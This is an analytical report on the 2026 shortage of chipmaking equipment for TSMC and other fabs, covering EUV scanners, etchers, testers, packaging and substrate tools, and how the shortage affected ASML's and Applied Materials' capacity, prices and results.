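The newest processors need more deposition and etching than earlier ones. Transistors in TSMC's N2 process are made of stacked thin silicon sheets. The gate, which switches the current, wraps around each sheet. To build these transistors, a deposition tool first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. An etcher then removes the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon, and atomic layer deposition coats the narrow gaps that remain. A fab that makes the same number of wafers on N2 as on N3 therefore needs more capacity for these steps.

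HBM adds to the demand. Signals travel up and down a memory stack through thousands of copper-filled holes in each chip. Etchers cut the holes, deposition tools line them, and another machine fills them with copper. The interposer under an AI processor can need similar holes.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron earn most of their equipment revenue from deposition and etching, and all three appear in the ETNews report. The reported range probably describes these tools best. In the newspaper's example, a machine that normally takes six months to arrive would take nine to twelve months in 2026. ASM International, an important maker of atomic layer deposition tools, is not on the newspaper's list.

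*Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge*, a second-hand account, lists deposition and etching machines as in short supply, with waits of up to 24 months. Rißka writes that AMEC, a large Chinese toolmaker best known for its etchers, reportedly delivers high-quality machines in nine months. That is shorter than 24 months but longer than the six months in the ETNews example. Rißka expects Chinese chipmakers such as CXMT, YMTC and SMIC to benefit first, so AMEC's faster delivery would do little for TSMC directly.

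TSMC's Wei did not single out deposition or etching tools when he spoke about tight equipment supply in April and June. The evidence that these tools are scarce is fairly good but comes mainly from the trade press.

### Inspection and measurement tools

Inspection matters more for AI processors because they are so large. A simple formula gives the share of chips without a defect:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

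With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 90% of 1-square-centimetre chips have no defect, compared with 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips. If a fault in one tool raises the defect rate to 0.12, the fab loses about 2% of its good small chips but 15% of its good large ones. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits, so that a processor with a defect can still be sold. Even so, each day a fault goes unnoticed costs far more when the fab is making large chips.

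KLA is the biggest maker of inspection and measurement tools, and its inclusion in the ETNews report is the main sign that these tools are taking longer to arrive. The evidence is weak because the report gives a single range of delivery times for five companies with very different products, and KLA could be at the bottom of it. Applied Materials and Hitachi High-Tech also sell such tools, but the report does not give delivery times for theirs.

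A fab can also manage with somewhat fewer inspection tools. Every wafer must go through every etching step, but engineers can inspect one wafer in ten instead of one in five if they accept a higher risk of missing a problem. A shortage of inspection tools might therefore show up first as lower yield. Longer waits for these tools are plausible, but the available evidence gives no good reason to call the tools a bottleneck.

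### Packaging tools

Advanced packaging begins with grinding, which removes most of the silicon from the back of the wafer. A finished wafer is about three quarters of a millimetre thick, and the memory chips in HBM have to be much thinner so that a dozen or more can fit in one stack. Dicing then separates the chips, and bonding joins them to each other or to the interposer. Japan's Disco dominates grinding and dicing. The main makers of bonders for this work include Besi, ASMPT and South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor.

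Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. But capacity also depends on buildings, trained staff and materials, so this shortage does not prove that packaging machines are hard to buy.

The most specific evidence about the machines themselves concerns unnamed Korean suppliers. One sells Micron tools for packaging and testing, which the industry calls the back end. Its lead times were about 1.5 times as long as usual, according to ifeng's account of the ETNews report. The company that supplies both TSMC and Micron sells tools for wafer processing as well as the back end. The wait for its tools had roughly doubled to six to eight months, and 俊熹 adds that the wait for some of its products had passed a year. Neither case can be tied to grinders, saws or bonders, and neither is evidence about Disco or Besi.

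The wait for these packaging tools has doubled to six to eight months, but it is still shorter than the normal wait for an EUV scanner. If TSMC underestimates how many packaging tools it needs, it can correct the mistake within a year if it has the cleanroom space, while the same mistake with EUV scanners takes much longer to fix.

### Testers

On TSMC's July call, Wei said testers were "in shortage", using them as his example of the bottlenecks that TSMC moves money to fix. This is the clearest public statement by a buyer about one type of tool.

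The shortage may mean that Advantest and Teradyne, the two main makers, could not deliver enough testers, or that TSMC had planned for too few and was now buying more. Wei's next remark, that TSMC had to put more capex into testers or other areas, fits the second explanation slightly better, since extra money helps only if someone can supply the machines. The second explanation is also easier to reconcile with chief financial officer Wendell Huang's statement on the same call that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. A temporary shortage that TSMC expects to fix by buying more machines need not disrupt those plans.

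Testers were also becoming harder to build. Wang (2026), in *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch*, reported in June that tester makers faced severe shortages of components, including processors and FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. AI data centres were competing for the same components, so AI demand both increased the need for testers and slowed their production. TSMC probably faced more testing than it had planned for and slower tester deliveries.

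There is no reliable figure for tester lead times in 2026. *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* lists testing machines among tools with waits of up to 24 months, but 24 months is the upper limit for the whole group.

### Why AI chips need more test time

Much of the testing of a processor checks its flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, and the logic between them. Designers link the cells into long chains. The tester feeds a pattern of ones and zeros into each chain, lets the chip run for a moment, and then reads out the result while feeding in the next pattern. For one set of patterns:

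test time = number of patterns × cells per chain ÷ cells shifted per second

With 20,000 patterns, 5,000 cells in each chain and a rate of 100 million a second, this takes one second. A chip with twice as many cells in the same number of chains takes two seconds, and it usually needs more patterns. Designers can add chains or compress the data, but the chip has a limited number of contacts to carry signals in and out. Power also limits testing, because the chip can overheat or its voltage can drop if too many cells switch at once, so engineers may have to test one area after another. They also repeat tests at different voltages and temperatures, and run separate tests on the chip's built-in memory and its connections to HBM.

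AI processors go through more rounds of testing too. Suppose a package contains two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and any bad part ruins it. If each part has a 95% chance of being good, only 60% of packages will work, even if assembly is perfect. If earlier tests raise that chance to 99%, the share rises to 90%. More testing before assembly is therefore worth the money. The finished package still needs its own test because assembly can cause new faults.

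A tester can often check several small chips at once. A large AI processor may use so many of the tester's connections, and so much of its power and cooling, that the machine can handle only one. The number of chips that one tester can check in a month is:

chips per month = chips tested at once × available seconds in the month ÷ seconds per test

If a tester runs for 80% of a 30-day month, it has about 34,560 minutes of testing time. It could test about 138,000 small chips in that time if it tested four at once and each batch took one minute. If it tested AI processors one at a time for ten minutes each, it could test only about 3,500. Testing 100,000 AI processors a month would therefore require 29 testers, while one tester could handle the same number of small chips.

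A shortage of testers can appear even if chip output doesn't rise. In this illustrative example, if a new product takes 15 minutes to test instead of ten, the same 100,000 processors need 44 testers instead of 29. TSMC may learn the final test time only late in a product's development, which would leave little time to order the extra machines.

### Tools for making substrates

The substrate connects the fine wiring of a chip package to the much coarser wiring of a circuit board. Manufacturers build it in layers on a large panel. One machine presses an insulating film onto the panel, and a laser drills tiny holes in the film. Other machines print the wiring pattern and plate it with copper, and the cycle repeats. The usual film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after the Japanese company that makes it.

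At Semicon Taiwan in September, where Cliff Hou described TSMC's tool forecast, Unimicron's chairman, Chien Shan-chieh, said that AI had made the shortage of substrates worse. According to the Taipei Times, he said that essential machines and materials often come from small and medium-sized Japanese firms, which are under capacity pressure themselves. Unimicron had held more than a dozen in-depth meetings with customers and these suppliers over the previous 18 months, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). Unimicron therefore probably knew about the problem well before TSMC's tool forecast began to rise.

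AI packages need larger substrates with more layers, which take more machine time to make. A substrate twice as wide and twice as long takes up four times as much of the panel. If it also has twice as many layers, the panel goes through the cycle twice as often, so each substrate uses eight times as much machine time, before counting the extra losses from defects. A substrate maker that switched to these larger substrates could double its equipment and still produce fewer units than before.

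Chien buys these tools, so the statement is good evidence that some of them are scarce. It is weaker evidence of how scarce they are, because the published accounts give no lead times and do not separate machines from materials. A shortage of film would slow production as much as a shortage of laser drills, but more machines would not solve it.

TrendForce also mentions technology for through-glass vias (TGV), holes that carry connections through a sheet of glass. Future glass substrates, which should stay flatter than today's substrates as packages grow, would need these holes. When an analyst asked about glass in July, Wei said most of TSMC's packaging still used CoWoS and its work on alternatives needed about another year to mature. A shortage of TGV tools would therefore mainly affect later products.

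Tools for making substrates are probably not part of TSMC's tool forecast, because companies such as Unimicron buy them and sell the finished substrates. A shortage of these tools can still delay AI chips, since a processor cannot go into a server without a substrate.

### The evidence for each type of tool

The table lists the best-supported cases of scarcity first. Most of the lead times are trade press figures for groups of products, so they are only a rough guide to any single machine.

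| Tool | Main makers | Evidence of scarcity | Lead time in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV scanners | ASML | Strong for 2027 and 2028: the maker expects demand to exceed its planned capacity (Nordqvist) | No figure in months; normally well over a year. Some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030 (trend.at) |
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | Fairly strong: ASML's warning probably covers them too | No separate figure |
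| Testers | Advantest, Teradyne | Strong: a buyer called them short in July (TSMC), and their makers lacked parts (Wang) | No reliable figure |
| Substrate tools | Many small and medium-sized Japanese companies | Fairly strong: a buyer described suppliers under capacity pressure (Taipei Times) | No figure |
| Deposition tools and etchers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Moderate: trade press only | About 9–12 months for a tool that used to take six (JRJ); 18–24 months in Chinese reports (Rißka) |
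| Packaging tools | Disco, Besi, ASMPT, Hanmi | Weak: reports about unnamed Korean suppliers | About 1.5 times the usual wait at one supplier (ifeng); 6–8 months instead of 3–4 at another (JRJ) |
| Inspection and measurement tools | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | Weak: KLA is one of five companies in the ETNews report | No separate figure |
| Simpler DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon, Canon | No direct evidence of a shortage | No separate figure |

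## Why can toolmakers not simply build more?

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and cannot meet demand, so it is raising output. But each scanner needs parts that only one company makes, and ASML must order them long before it knows how many scanners it will sell. Makers of etching and deposition tools can expand faster, but they also depend on a few suppliers and remember how quickly orders fell after the last boom.

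### The parts of an EUV scanner

The scanner's light source produces EUV light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, at which no ordinary lamp gives enough light. It shoots tiny droplets of molten tin into a vacuum, about 50,000 a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, in which a chain of amplifiers makes a weak infrared pulse about 10,000 times stronger. ASML builds most of the rest of the source.

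Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss, also German, is the only supplier of these optics. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and reflects about 70% of the light at best. The rest is lost at every bounce:

share of light left = 0.7^(number of reflections)

Each surface reflects 70% of the light that reaches it, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections, including the one off the mask. If each surface reflected 65%, less than half as much light would reach the wafer, and the scanner would print far fewer wafers an hour. The mirrors' shape also has to be correct to a fraction of a nanometre. Zeiss achieves this by removing a little material, measuring the surface and repeating the process many times. To make more mirrors, it needs more polishing and measuring equipment, and more people who can use it.

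The other main modules are the stages, which move the wafer and the mask at high speed and position them to within nanometres. The scanner also needs a vacuum system, a frame and control electronics. ASML can buy many of the simpler parts from more than one company, but it cannot finish more scanners than it has lasers or sets of optics.

ASML assembles and tests the machines in its cleanrooms in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands. Its staff then take each scanner apart for shipping, and a field team rebuilds it in the customer's fab. The number that a factory can finish depends on how long each one occupies an assembly bay:

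scanners per year = number of bays × 12 ÷ months each scanner spends in a bay

A factory with 22 bays can produce 66 scanners a year if each scanner occupies a bay for four months, or 88 if each takes three. ASML can shorten that time by having suppliers test their modules more fully, or by leaving some final tests until the machine is in the customer's fab, as it did during the last shortage. Testing in the fab gives the field teams more work. Hiring engineers raises output only after a delay, because experienced engineers get less of their own work done while they train new ones.

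ASML's account suggests that space is not the main limit. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms. On the July earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the question was how fast the company could carry out the increase. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen added that if customers wanted considerably more than the plan for 2027, ASML would have to go back through its whole supply chain to see what else was possible. In the prepared remarks published by ASML (2026), Fouquet credited the higher output so far to suppliers, the company's factories and its installation teams.

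### How a low forecast held back immersion scanners

ASML's immersion scanners show how long a supplier takes to change its production plans. In October 2025, ASML (2025) expected its DUV business to shrink in 2026 because of lower demand from China. Dassen explained in July 2026 that ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion systems than customers turned out to want. Shipments were therefore low in the first half of 2026, just as chipmakers were speeding up their expansion.

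"We had to reaccelerate our output," ASML said in a video interview (ASML, 2026). At the time, it expected to ship roughly as many immersion scanners in 2026 as in 2025, despite very strong demand. The scanners were a mature product, and ASML and Zeiss had been making them at that rate a year earlier, but output recovered only in the second half of 2026.

EUV scanners have a similar problem. In 2026, ASML was selling the last of an older model, the D. An analyst suggested that continued demand for 3-nanometre chips should keep the D in production, but Dassen replied that it used a specific part and that at some point ASML would be "done". The transcript is garbled here, but the part is probably a set of Zeiss optics. If so, ASML cannot keep making an old model just because demand lasts longer than expected.

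### ASML's output through 2028

ASML published its expansion plan on 15 July 2026, the day before TSMC's earnings call. ASML gave percentages for 2027 and 2028, and Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts these into numbers of machines.

| Year | Low-NA EUV scanners | Immersion DUV scanners | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | About 65 | About 130 | Expected shipments |
| 2027 | About 85 | About 170 | Planned in July |
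| 2028 | About 110 | About 220 | Under study in July; ASML has sought a larger increase since October |

The EUV capacity ASML ships will grow faster than the number of scanners, because the company will ship newer models in 2027 that print more wafers an hour. Dassen estimated that shipping 30% more scanners that year would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments. If 2028's scanners are as productive as 2027's, another 30% increase in shipments would bring the capacity shipped that year to about 1.9 times the 2026 level (1.45 × 1.3).

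TSMC's forecast of its tool needs happened to rise by the same multiple in about seven months, while ASML's shipments would take two years to grow that much. The two are not directly comparable, because TSMC was estimating its need for all kinds of tools and ASML has other customers.

In July, Dassen described 85 scanners as a balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML was asking of its suppliers. Fouquet said ASML had the capacity to meet demand, but that demand for 2027 had not settled and demand for 2028 certainly had not. By October, demand had outgrown the plan for both years. ASML responded by looking for ways to add more capacity, "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). This wording suggests ASML saw little room to do more in 2027.

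Xinhua reports that ASML also began building its second major campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. That is too late to add much to output in 2027, but the campus would let ASML grow beyond what its present cleanrooms allow.

### Etchers and deposition tools

Etchers are easier to make in larger numbers than EUV scanners. They are much quicker to assemble, and no single part is as hard to replace as the scanner's Zeiss optics. A typical etcher has several nearly identical vacuum chambers around a central robot, and each chamber needs gas, pumps and electrical power. Most deposition tools have a similar layout. To build more etchers, the manufacturer can set up more assembly lines or contract out some of the work.

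| Part | What it does | Examples of suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum valves | Seal the chamber and control its pressure | VAT (Switzerland) |
| Pumps | Remove air and used gases | Edwards (UK), Ebara (Japan) |
| Ceramic parts | Hold the wafer and protect the chamber from plasma | Kyocera, NGK (Japan) |
| Power supplies | Create and control the plasma | Advanced Energy, MKS (US) |

Competing toolmakers buy parts from the same suppliers. If Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron each want 30% more valves, a company that supplies all three must make 30% more too. One missing valve can keep an otherwise complete machine from shipping. Switching suppliers is slow because chipmakers usually want to test and approve the new parts first. Even a slightly different ceramic can shed particles or change how the plasma behaves. The 40-month waits for parts that Wang reported in September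 suggest that more assembly space alone will not raise output.

ASML gives its capacity as a number of machines, but the makers of etchers and deposition tools sell many different products and usually announce new buildings instead. Lam opened a large factory in Malaysia in 2021, and Applied Materials started work on an expansion in Singapore in late 2022. In 2025, Tokyo Electron began constructing a production building for its etcher business in Miyagi, northern Japan, which it planned to complete in 2027. These projects add room for assembly, but output will also depend on parts, staff and the mix of orders.

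### Small changes in chip demand, large changes in tool orders

Toolmakers have an economic reason to be careful as well. A chipmaker buys tools mainly to add capacity, so its orders depend on how fast demand for chips is growing. A simple model is:

tool purchases = existing capacity × (growth rate + share of tools replaced)

Suppose a chipmaker starts with 100 units of capacity, replaces 2% of its tools each year, and always adds exactly enough capacity to match demand.

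| Year | Growth in chip demand | Tool purchases | Change in tool purchases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 12.0 | |
| 2 | 15% | 18.7 | +56% |
| 3 | 5% | 8.9 | −53% |
| 4 | 0% | 2.7 | −70% |

In this example, tool purchases drop by more than half in the third year because chip demand grows more slowly, even though it never falls. A toolmaker that expanded to meet the second year's orders would have most of its factory idle by the fourth. The swings can be even larger for its suppliers. A company that makes machines for polishing mirrors, for instance, sells most of them when the mirror maker is expanding.

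Real orders are less extreme, because chipmakers plan several years ahead and cannot add capacity in exact amounts, but they still change much faster than sales. ASML's sales were €7.5 billion in the third quarter of both 2024 and 2025, while its new orders rose from €2.6 billion (ASML, 2024) to €5.4 billion (ASML, 2025). A single quarter can exaggerate the change because orders for expensive machines are uneven, but a company that set its output by orders alone would have had to double it within a year.

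The outlook can change just as fast. In July 2025 ASML said it could not confirm that it would grow in 2026, and its shares fell 11.4% in a day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip gear provider ASML shares drop 11% on cautious 2026 growth outlook* (2025). Three months later it said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below 2025 sales. By October 2026 it expected them to be more than a third higher. Preparing for too few immersion scanners was consistent with what ASML was telling investors at the time, though it looks like a mistake in hindsight.

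Politics adds to the uncertainty. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and governments could restrict more of that trade. Nordqvist points out that both trade rules and spending plans can change before ASML delivers the machines it has prepared to build.

ASML also loses less by waiting to expand, because it has a monopoly on EUV scanners. If Lam cannot deliver an etcher in time, the customer may switch to Tokyo Electron and stay there. A chipmaker that cannot get an EUV scanner has no other supplier, so ASML may still make the sale a year later. ASML still takes some risk if it waits too long, because customers may redesign their processes to use fewer EUV steps or cancel a fab altogether.

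### When buyers ask for more than they need

A shortage gives buyers a reason to ask for more machines than they need. If a chipmaker needs ten machines but expects to receive only 60% of what it asks for, it can ask for 17. If all buyers do this, a toolmaker that can build 60 machines sees requests rise from 100 to 167, even though buyers still need only 100. It can then fill only 36% of the requests, which gives buyers a reason to ask for even more.

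When a tool has more than one supplier, a buyer can also place duplicate orders. It might order testers from both Advantest and Teradyne, for example, and cancel with the slower company. Buyers cancel the duplicates when supply improves, so toolmakers lose orders just as their new capacity becomes available.

ASML can still count the same demand twice, even though a chipmaker cannot get around ASML this way. Two chipmakers may each order scanners hoping to win the same customer, and only one will get the business. Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas, is a possible example. A news report carried by Euronext quotes Dassen as saying that ASML's expansion takes Terafab's needs into account. The factory is meant to supply SpaceX and Tesla, but TSMC and Samsung already make chips for Tesla. If they also plan for Tesla's growth, some of their scanners may not be needed.

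Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the demand in 2026 was duplicated. The figures for 2027 are more reliable because ASML already had orders for nearly all of the EUV output it planned for that year. Its plans for 2028 rely more on forecasts, which customers can easily raise. TSMC has the same problem with its own customers' requests.

### After the last shortage

The boom of 2021–2022 ended with a sharp fall in orders. During the pandemic, people bought more electronics, chips ran short, and chipmakers rushed to expand. By the second half of 2022, demand for phones and PCs was falling. That September, Micron cut its planned spending on wafer-processing tools by nearly half, and in October SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. TSMC lowered its 2022 capital spending budget from $40–44 billion to about $36 billion, attributing roughly half of the cut to late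 tools and the rest to a weaker outlook. It spent about $30 billion in each of the next two years.

Worldwide chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023. Lam depends heavily on memory makers, and its quarterly revenue fell by 39% in six months, from $5.3 billion at the end of 2022 to $3.2 billion in mid-2023. It cut about 1,300 jobs. The memory slump and export restrictions on sales to China both contributed to the fall in revenue.

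In November 2022, ASML announced plans to be able to build 90 low-NA EUV scanners a year by 2025–2026. It had a large backlog and strong Chinese demand, and its total sales rose in 2023. But its EUV sales fell short of its hopes, at 53 scanners in 2023 and 44 in 2024, and in 2026 its capacity was only about 65 a year. If ASML and its suppliers had hired enough workers to build 90 in 2024, they would have had work for about half of them.

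That earlier plan may help explain why ASML could promise two 30% increases without new cleanrooms. ASML probably already had some of the space, intended for demand that came later than it had expected. The plan for 110 scanners in 2028 exceeds the old target, so ASML must also expect to use its space more efficiently.

### What chipmakers offer in return

Chipmakers argue that this boom will last longer. Early in 2026, memory makers told ASML that they had sold all of that year's output and expected supply to stay tight beyond it, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July, processor and memory makers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which gave them more confidence to expand. These agreements are better evidence of lasting demand than a forecast, if they are binding and the customers can afford to honour them.

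TSMC's Wendell Huang said in July that the company was very confident AI would keep growing for several years. TSMC has promised to plan with toolmakers in bad years as well as good, and they have some reason to trust that promise because it has kept investing through weak years. But TSMC cut its budget in 2022, and planning early with toolmakers does not oblige it to buy their tools.

A firm order is therefore more valuable to a toolmaker than a longer forecast. ASML had already received what Dassen called a significant number of low-NA EUV orders for 2028, and said it had not received orders so far ahead in many years. Nordqvist notes that customers' interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030 is not yet a sale, but it helps ASML decide when to hire and when to ask suppliers for more parts.

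In July, ASML did not have orders for all 110 of the EUV scanners it was considering for 2028, but Dassen said the company was "not waiting" for them. It was preparing on the basis of strong customer signals that had not yet become full deals. ASML is accepting some of the risk that those orders won't come, and its suppliers will have to accept some too if they expand on the same timetable.

Deposits can shift part of that risk to the buyer. ASML commonly takes down payments before it delivers a machine, which help to pay for parts and make it more expensive for the customer to cancel. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung went further, agreeing to buy shares in ASML and together contribute €1.38 billion to its research, largely to speed up the development of EUV machines. A similar deal could instead pay for capacity at ASML or Zeiss, though training staff and making the optics would still take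 time.

Higher prices are another way to pay toolmakers for the risk of expanding. Hsiao reports that ASML plans to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer. Dassen confirmed that the shortage gave ASML more freedom to set prices but said the effect would take time to appear because customers order machines far ahead.

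## What has the shortage meant for equipment suppliers?

By autumn 2026, toolmakers were selling far more than a year earlier and earning more on each sale. ASML's sales rose 55%, from €7.52 billion to €11.66 billion, in the three months to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Applied Materials' revenue rose 53%, to $10.41 billion, in the three months to 25 October, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). This growth probably came mostly from selling more equipment and services, and much less from higher prices.

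### Results at ASML and Applied Materials

| | ASML | Applied Materials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months to | 27 September 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
| Revenue | €11.66 billion | $10.41 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 55% | 53% |
| Gross margin (a year earlier) | 57.5% (51.6%) | 50.4% (48.0%) |
| Net income | €4.96 billion | $2.72 billion |
| New orders in the quarter | Not published since 2025 | Not published |
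| Revenue expected next quarter | €14.2–15.2 billion | $10.6–11.6 billion |
| Outlook for 2026 | Total sales of €44–45 billion | Sales of chipmaking systems up more than 40% |
| Outlook for 2027 | About 30% more EUV and immersion capacity | Further growth; largest customers' forecasts cover up to eight quarters |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Applied's revenue increase looks slightly stronger than it otherwise would because the comparison quarter was weak. Applied Materials (2025) reported that revenue in that quarter was 3% lower than a year earlier. Over two years, revenue has grown by about 48%.

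In November 2024, ASML told investors that it could reach annual sales of €44–60 billion by 2030, with a gross margin of 56–60%. It now expects to reach the bottom of that sales range four years early, and its latest quarterly margin was already within the target range. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on 10 June 2027, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

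Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that the company was building around a different number from its public forecast for 2027, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Equipment Stocks Just Got a Big 2027 Forecast From Applied Materials*. That number is presumably higher. A toolmaker has reason to prepare for more orders than it promises investors, because it wants to avoid both the embarrassment of missing a public forecast and the expense of running out of parts.

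ASML's and Applied's results are not a reliable guide to those of Lam Research, KLA or Tokyo Electron, which have a different mix of products and customers. They are even less useful for judging Advantest, which makes testers, because neither ASML nor Applied does.

### More tools or higher prices?

Toolmakers publish their revenue, but seldom enough detail to split its growth into quantity and price. ASML comes closest because it reports how many of its main machines it sells. It recorded sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, including a few of the newer high-NA type. In July 2026 it expected to ship about 65 low-NA scanners that year and to increase its EUV revenue by more than 45%. Those 65 scanners alone would be a 35% increase in quantity, so average revenue per machine would rise about 7%. If ASML also sells four high-NA scanners in 2026, quantity would rise 44% and average revenue per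 machine would barely change. The calculation is rough because the mix of models also affects the average, but it suggests that quantity mattered much more than price.

Sales of the older DUV machines are harder to interpret. ASML expected to ship about as many immersion scanners as in 2025, yet it forecast a 25% rise in sales of all systems other than EUV. In the same call, finance chief Roger Dassen said that shipments of dry DUV scanners, the simpler type without the film of water, had increased markedly and that customers were buying more measurement tools, so the forecast does not necessarily mean a large price increase.

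Services and upgrades were another large source of growth. They brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter, Nordqvist reports, compared with about €1.96 billion a year earlier. In July the company had expected only about €2.9 billion. The increase from a year earlier made up nearly a third of ASML's sales growth. An upgrade can let an installed scanner print more wafers an hour, and ASML can sell upgrades without building whole new machines. trend.at reports that chief executive Christophe Fouquet singled out upgrades as surprisingly strong.

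Margins give a second way to estimate the effect of price. If a company's costs per unit and its mix of products stay the same, the price increase that would explain a higher margin is:

price increase = (1 − old gross margin) ÷ (1 − new gross margin) − 1

If the whole improvement in margins came from higher prices, prices would have risen 14% at ASML and 5% at Applied. Adjusting revenue growth for those increases leaves 36% more volume at ASML and 46% more at Applied, so volume would still account for most of the growth.

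The real price increases could be lower than this, because margins also rise when a company sells more upgrades, which carry very high margins, or spreads its fixed costs over more machines. ASML gave upgrades as the main reason its second-quarter margin beat its forecast. The increases could also be higher if parts and wages became more expensive, since a company would then have needed to raise prices more to reach the same margin. With 5% higher unit costs, the calculation gives a price increase of about 20% at ASML and 10% at Applied.

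24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) attributes part of an earlier improvement at Applied to pricing power. The operating margin of Applied's systems business, which also deducts research and sales costs, rose from 33.2% to 38.0% in the quarter to July. Tight supply may have helped, but revenue growth alone can have much the same effect. If research and sales costs started at 15% of revenue and stayed the same in dollars while revenue grew 25%, they would fall to 12% of revenue, adding three points to the margin without any price change.

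### Why price increases take time to appear

In July, ASML was already using its new freedom to raise prices, but Dassen said the timing of the effect depended on each customer's orders. A machine delivered in late 2026 may sell at a price agreed in 2025.

Suppliers with the longest waits are generally the slowest to collect higher prices, although contracts can allow earlier adjustments. Suppose a toolmaker with a 12-month wait raises its prices by 10% in July 2026, for new orders only. It will still deliver machines at the old price through June 2027. If it ships the same number every month, its average price for 2027 will rise by only 5%, and its accounts won't show the full increase until 2028.

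This can also explain why C.C. Wei was already complaining about inflated tool prices in July, while ASML said most of the benefit was still to come. TSMC buys from many companies, some of which deliver within months.

A price increase is also hard to define when the machines keep improving. ASML's plan for 2027 would give customers 30% more EUV scanners but about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, so the average machine would have about 12% more capacity. If ASML raised its price per machine by the same percentage, chipmakers would pay no more for each unit of capacity. Dassen described this improvement as a "pretty strong runway" for raising prices.

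### Sales that slipped into later periods

ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, more than its sales for the whole year, and said in July 2026 that the backlog was still growing. A backlog can include orders that are on schedule, such as a scanner ordered for 2028 that arrives in 2028, so its size does not show how many sales have been delayed. To measure delayed sales, an outsider would need to know when customers had wanted each machine, and toolmakers do not publish that.

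The jump in sales that ASML expects in the fourth quarter also can't show how many tools were late, because toolmakers often deliver heavily at the end of the year. The middle of its forecast, €14.7 billion, is 26% above its third-quarter sales. A year earlier, when it was much less short of capacity, ASML had forecast a rise of about 27% between the same two quarters.

ASML's annual sales forecast is better evidence that output was near its limit. Although customers' forecasts rose between July and October, ASML raised only the bottom of its range for 2026 sales, from €43 billion to €44 billion, and left the top at €45 billion. With so little of the year left, it could turn little of the additional demand into sales before 2027.

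ASML expected its sales to makers of advanced processors to grow by just over 25% in 2026, while TSMC's forecast need for tools rose to 90% above its earlier plan. These figures are also consistent with much of the equipment still to be delivered, although the percentages have different baselines and ASML is only one of TSMC's suppliers.

During the last shortage, ASML shipped some scanners before finishing its usual factory tests, so it could not count the revenue until customers had accepted the machines. In July 2022, it expected this to move about €2.8 billion of revenue into 2023, although the customers already had those machines. A toolmaker's revenue can therefore be delayed without a delay at the customer's fab, and the reverse is also possible.

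### How scarcity changes the negotiation

In an ordinary year, TSMC can use its size to ask for discounts and let suppliers compete to equip its next production line. A shortage weakens its bargaining position. If Tokyo Electron has no free production slots, TSMC gains little by telling Lam Research that it might buy from Tokyo Electron instead. Lam also has other customers ready to take any machine that TSMC refuses.

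TSMC can also lose far more from a missing tool than from a higher price. If a $200 million scanner supports 5,000 wafers a month, and each wafer earns TSMC $10,000 more than it costs to process, a month without the scanner costs TSMC $50 million. A 10% price increase would add $20 million, the same amount TSMC would lose in 12 days without the scanner. As long as the scanner is what limits output, TSMC would do better to pay the increase than to argue for two weeks and lose its place in the queue.

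Hsiao cites another outlet's exclusive report that TSMC nevertheless resisted the increases ASML was planning in July. ASML didn't give a percentage or name any customer on its call that month.

ASML uses what it calls value-based pricing, which bases the price of a machine on its worth to the customer rather than what it costs to build. Taken literally, this would justify a very large price increase during a shortage, but ASML has several reasons not to raise TSMC's prices that much.

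ASML wants TSMC to adopt its next generation of machines, the high-NA scanners. On the July call, an analyst referred to TSMC's comments that they were too expensive, and Fouquet replied that their cost advantage would appear as the machines matured. Raising the price of standard scanners might make high-NA look better by comparison, but it would also give TSMC a reason to design future processes with fewer EUV steps. Because a process stays in production for many years, that would reduce ASML's sales long after the shortage had ended.

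TSMC gives suppliers early forecasts and works with them on tools for nodes in development. A supplier that loses TSMC's confidence may learn about the next process later than a competitor does. When demand for tools falls, the power to set terms can also shift from suppliers to TSMC.

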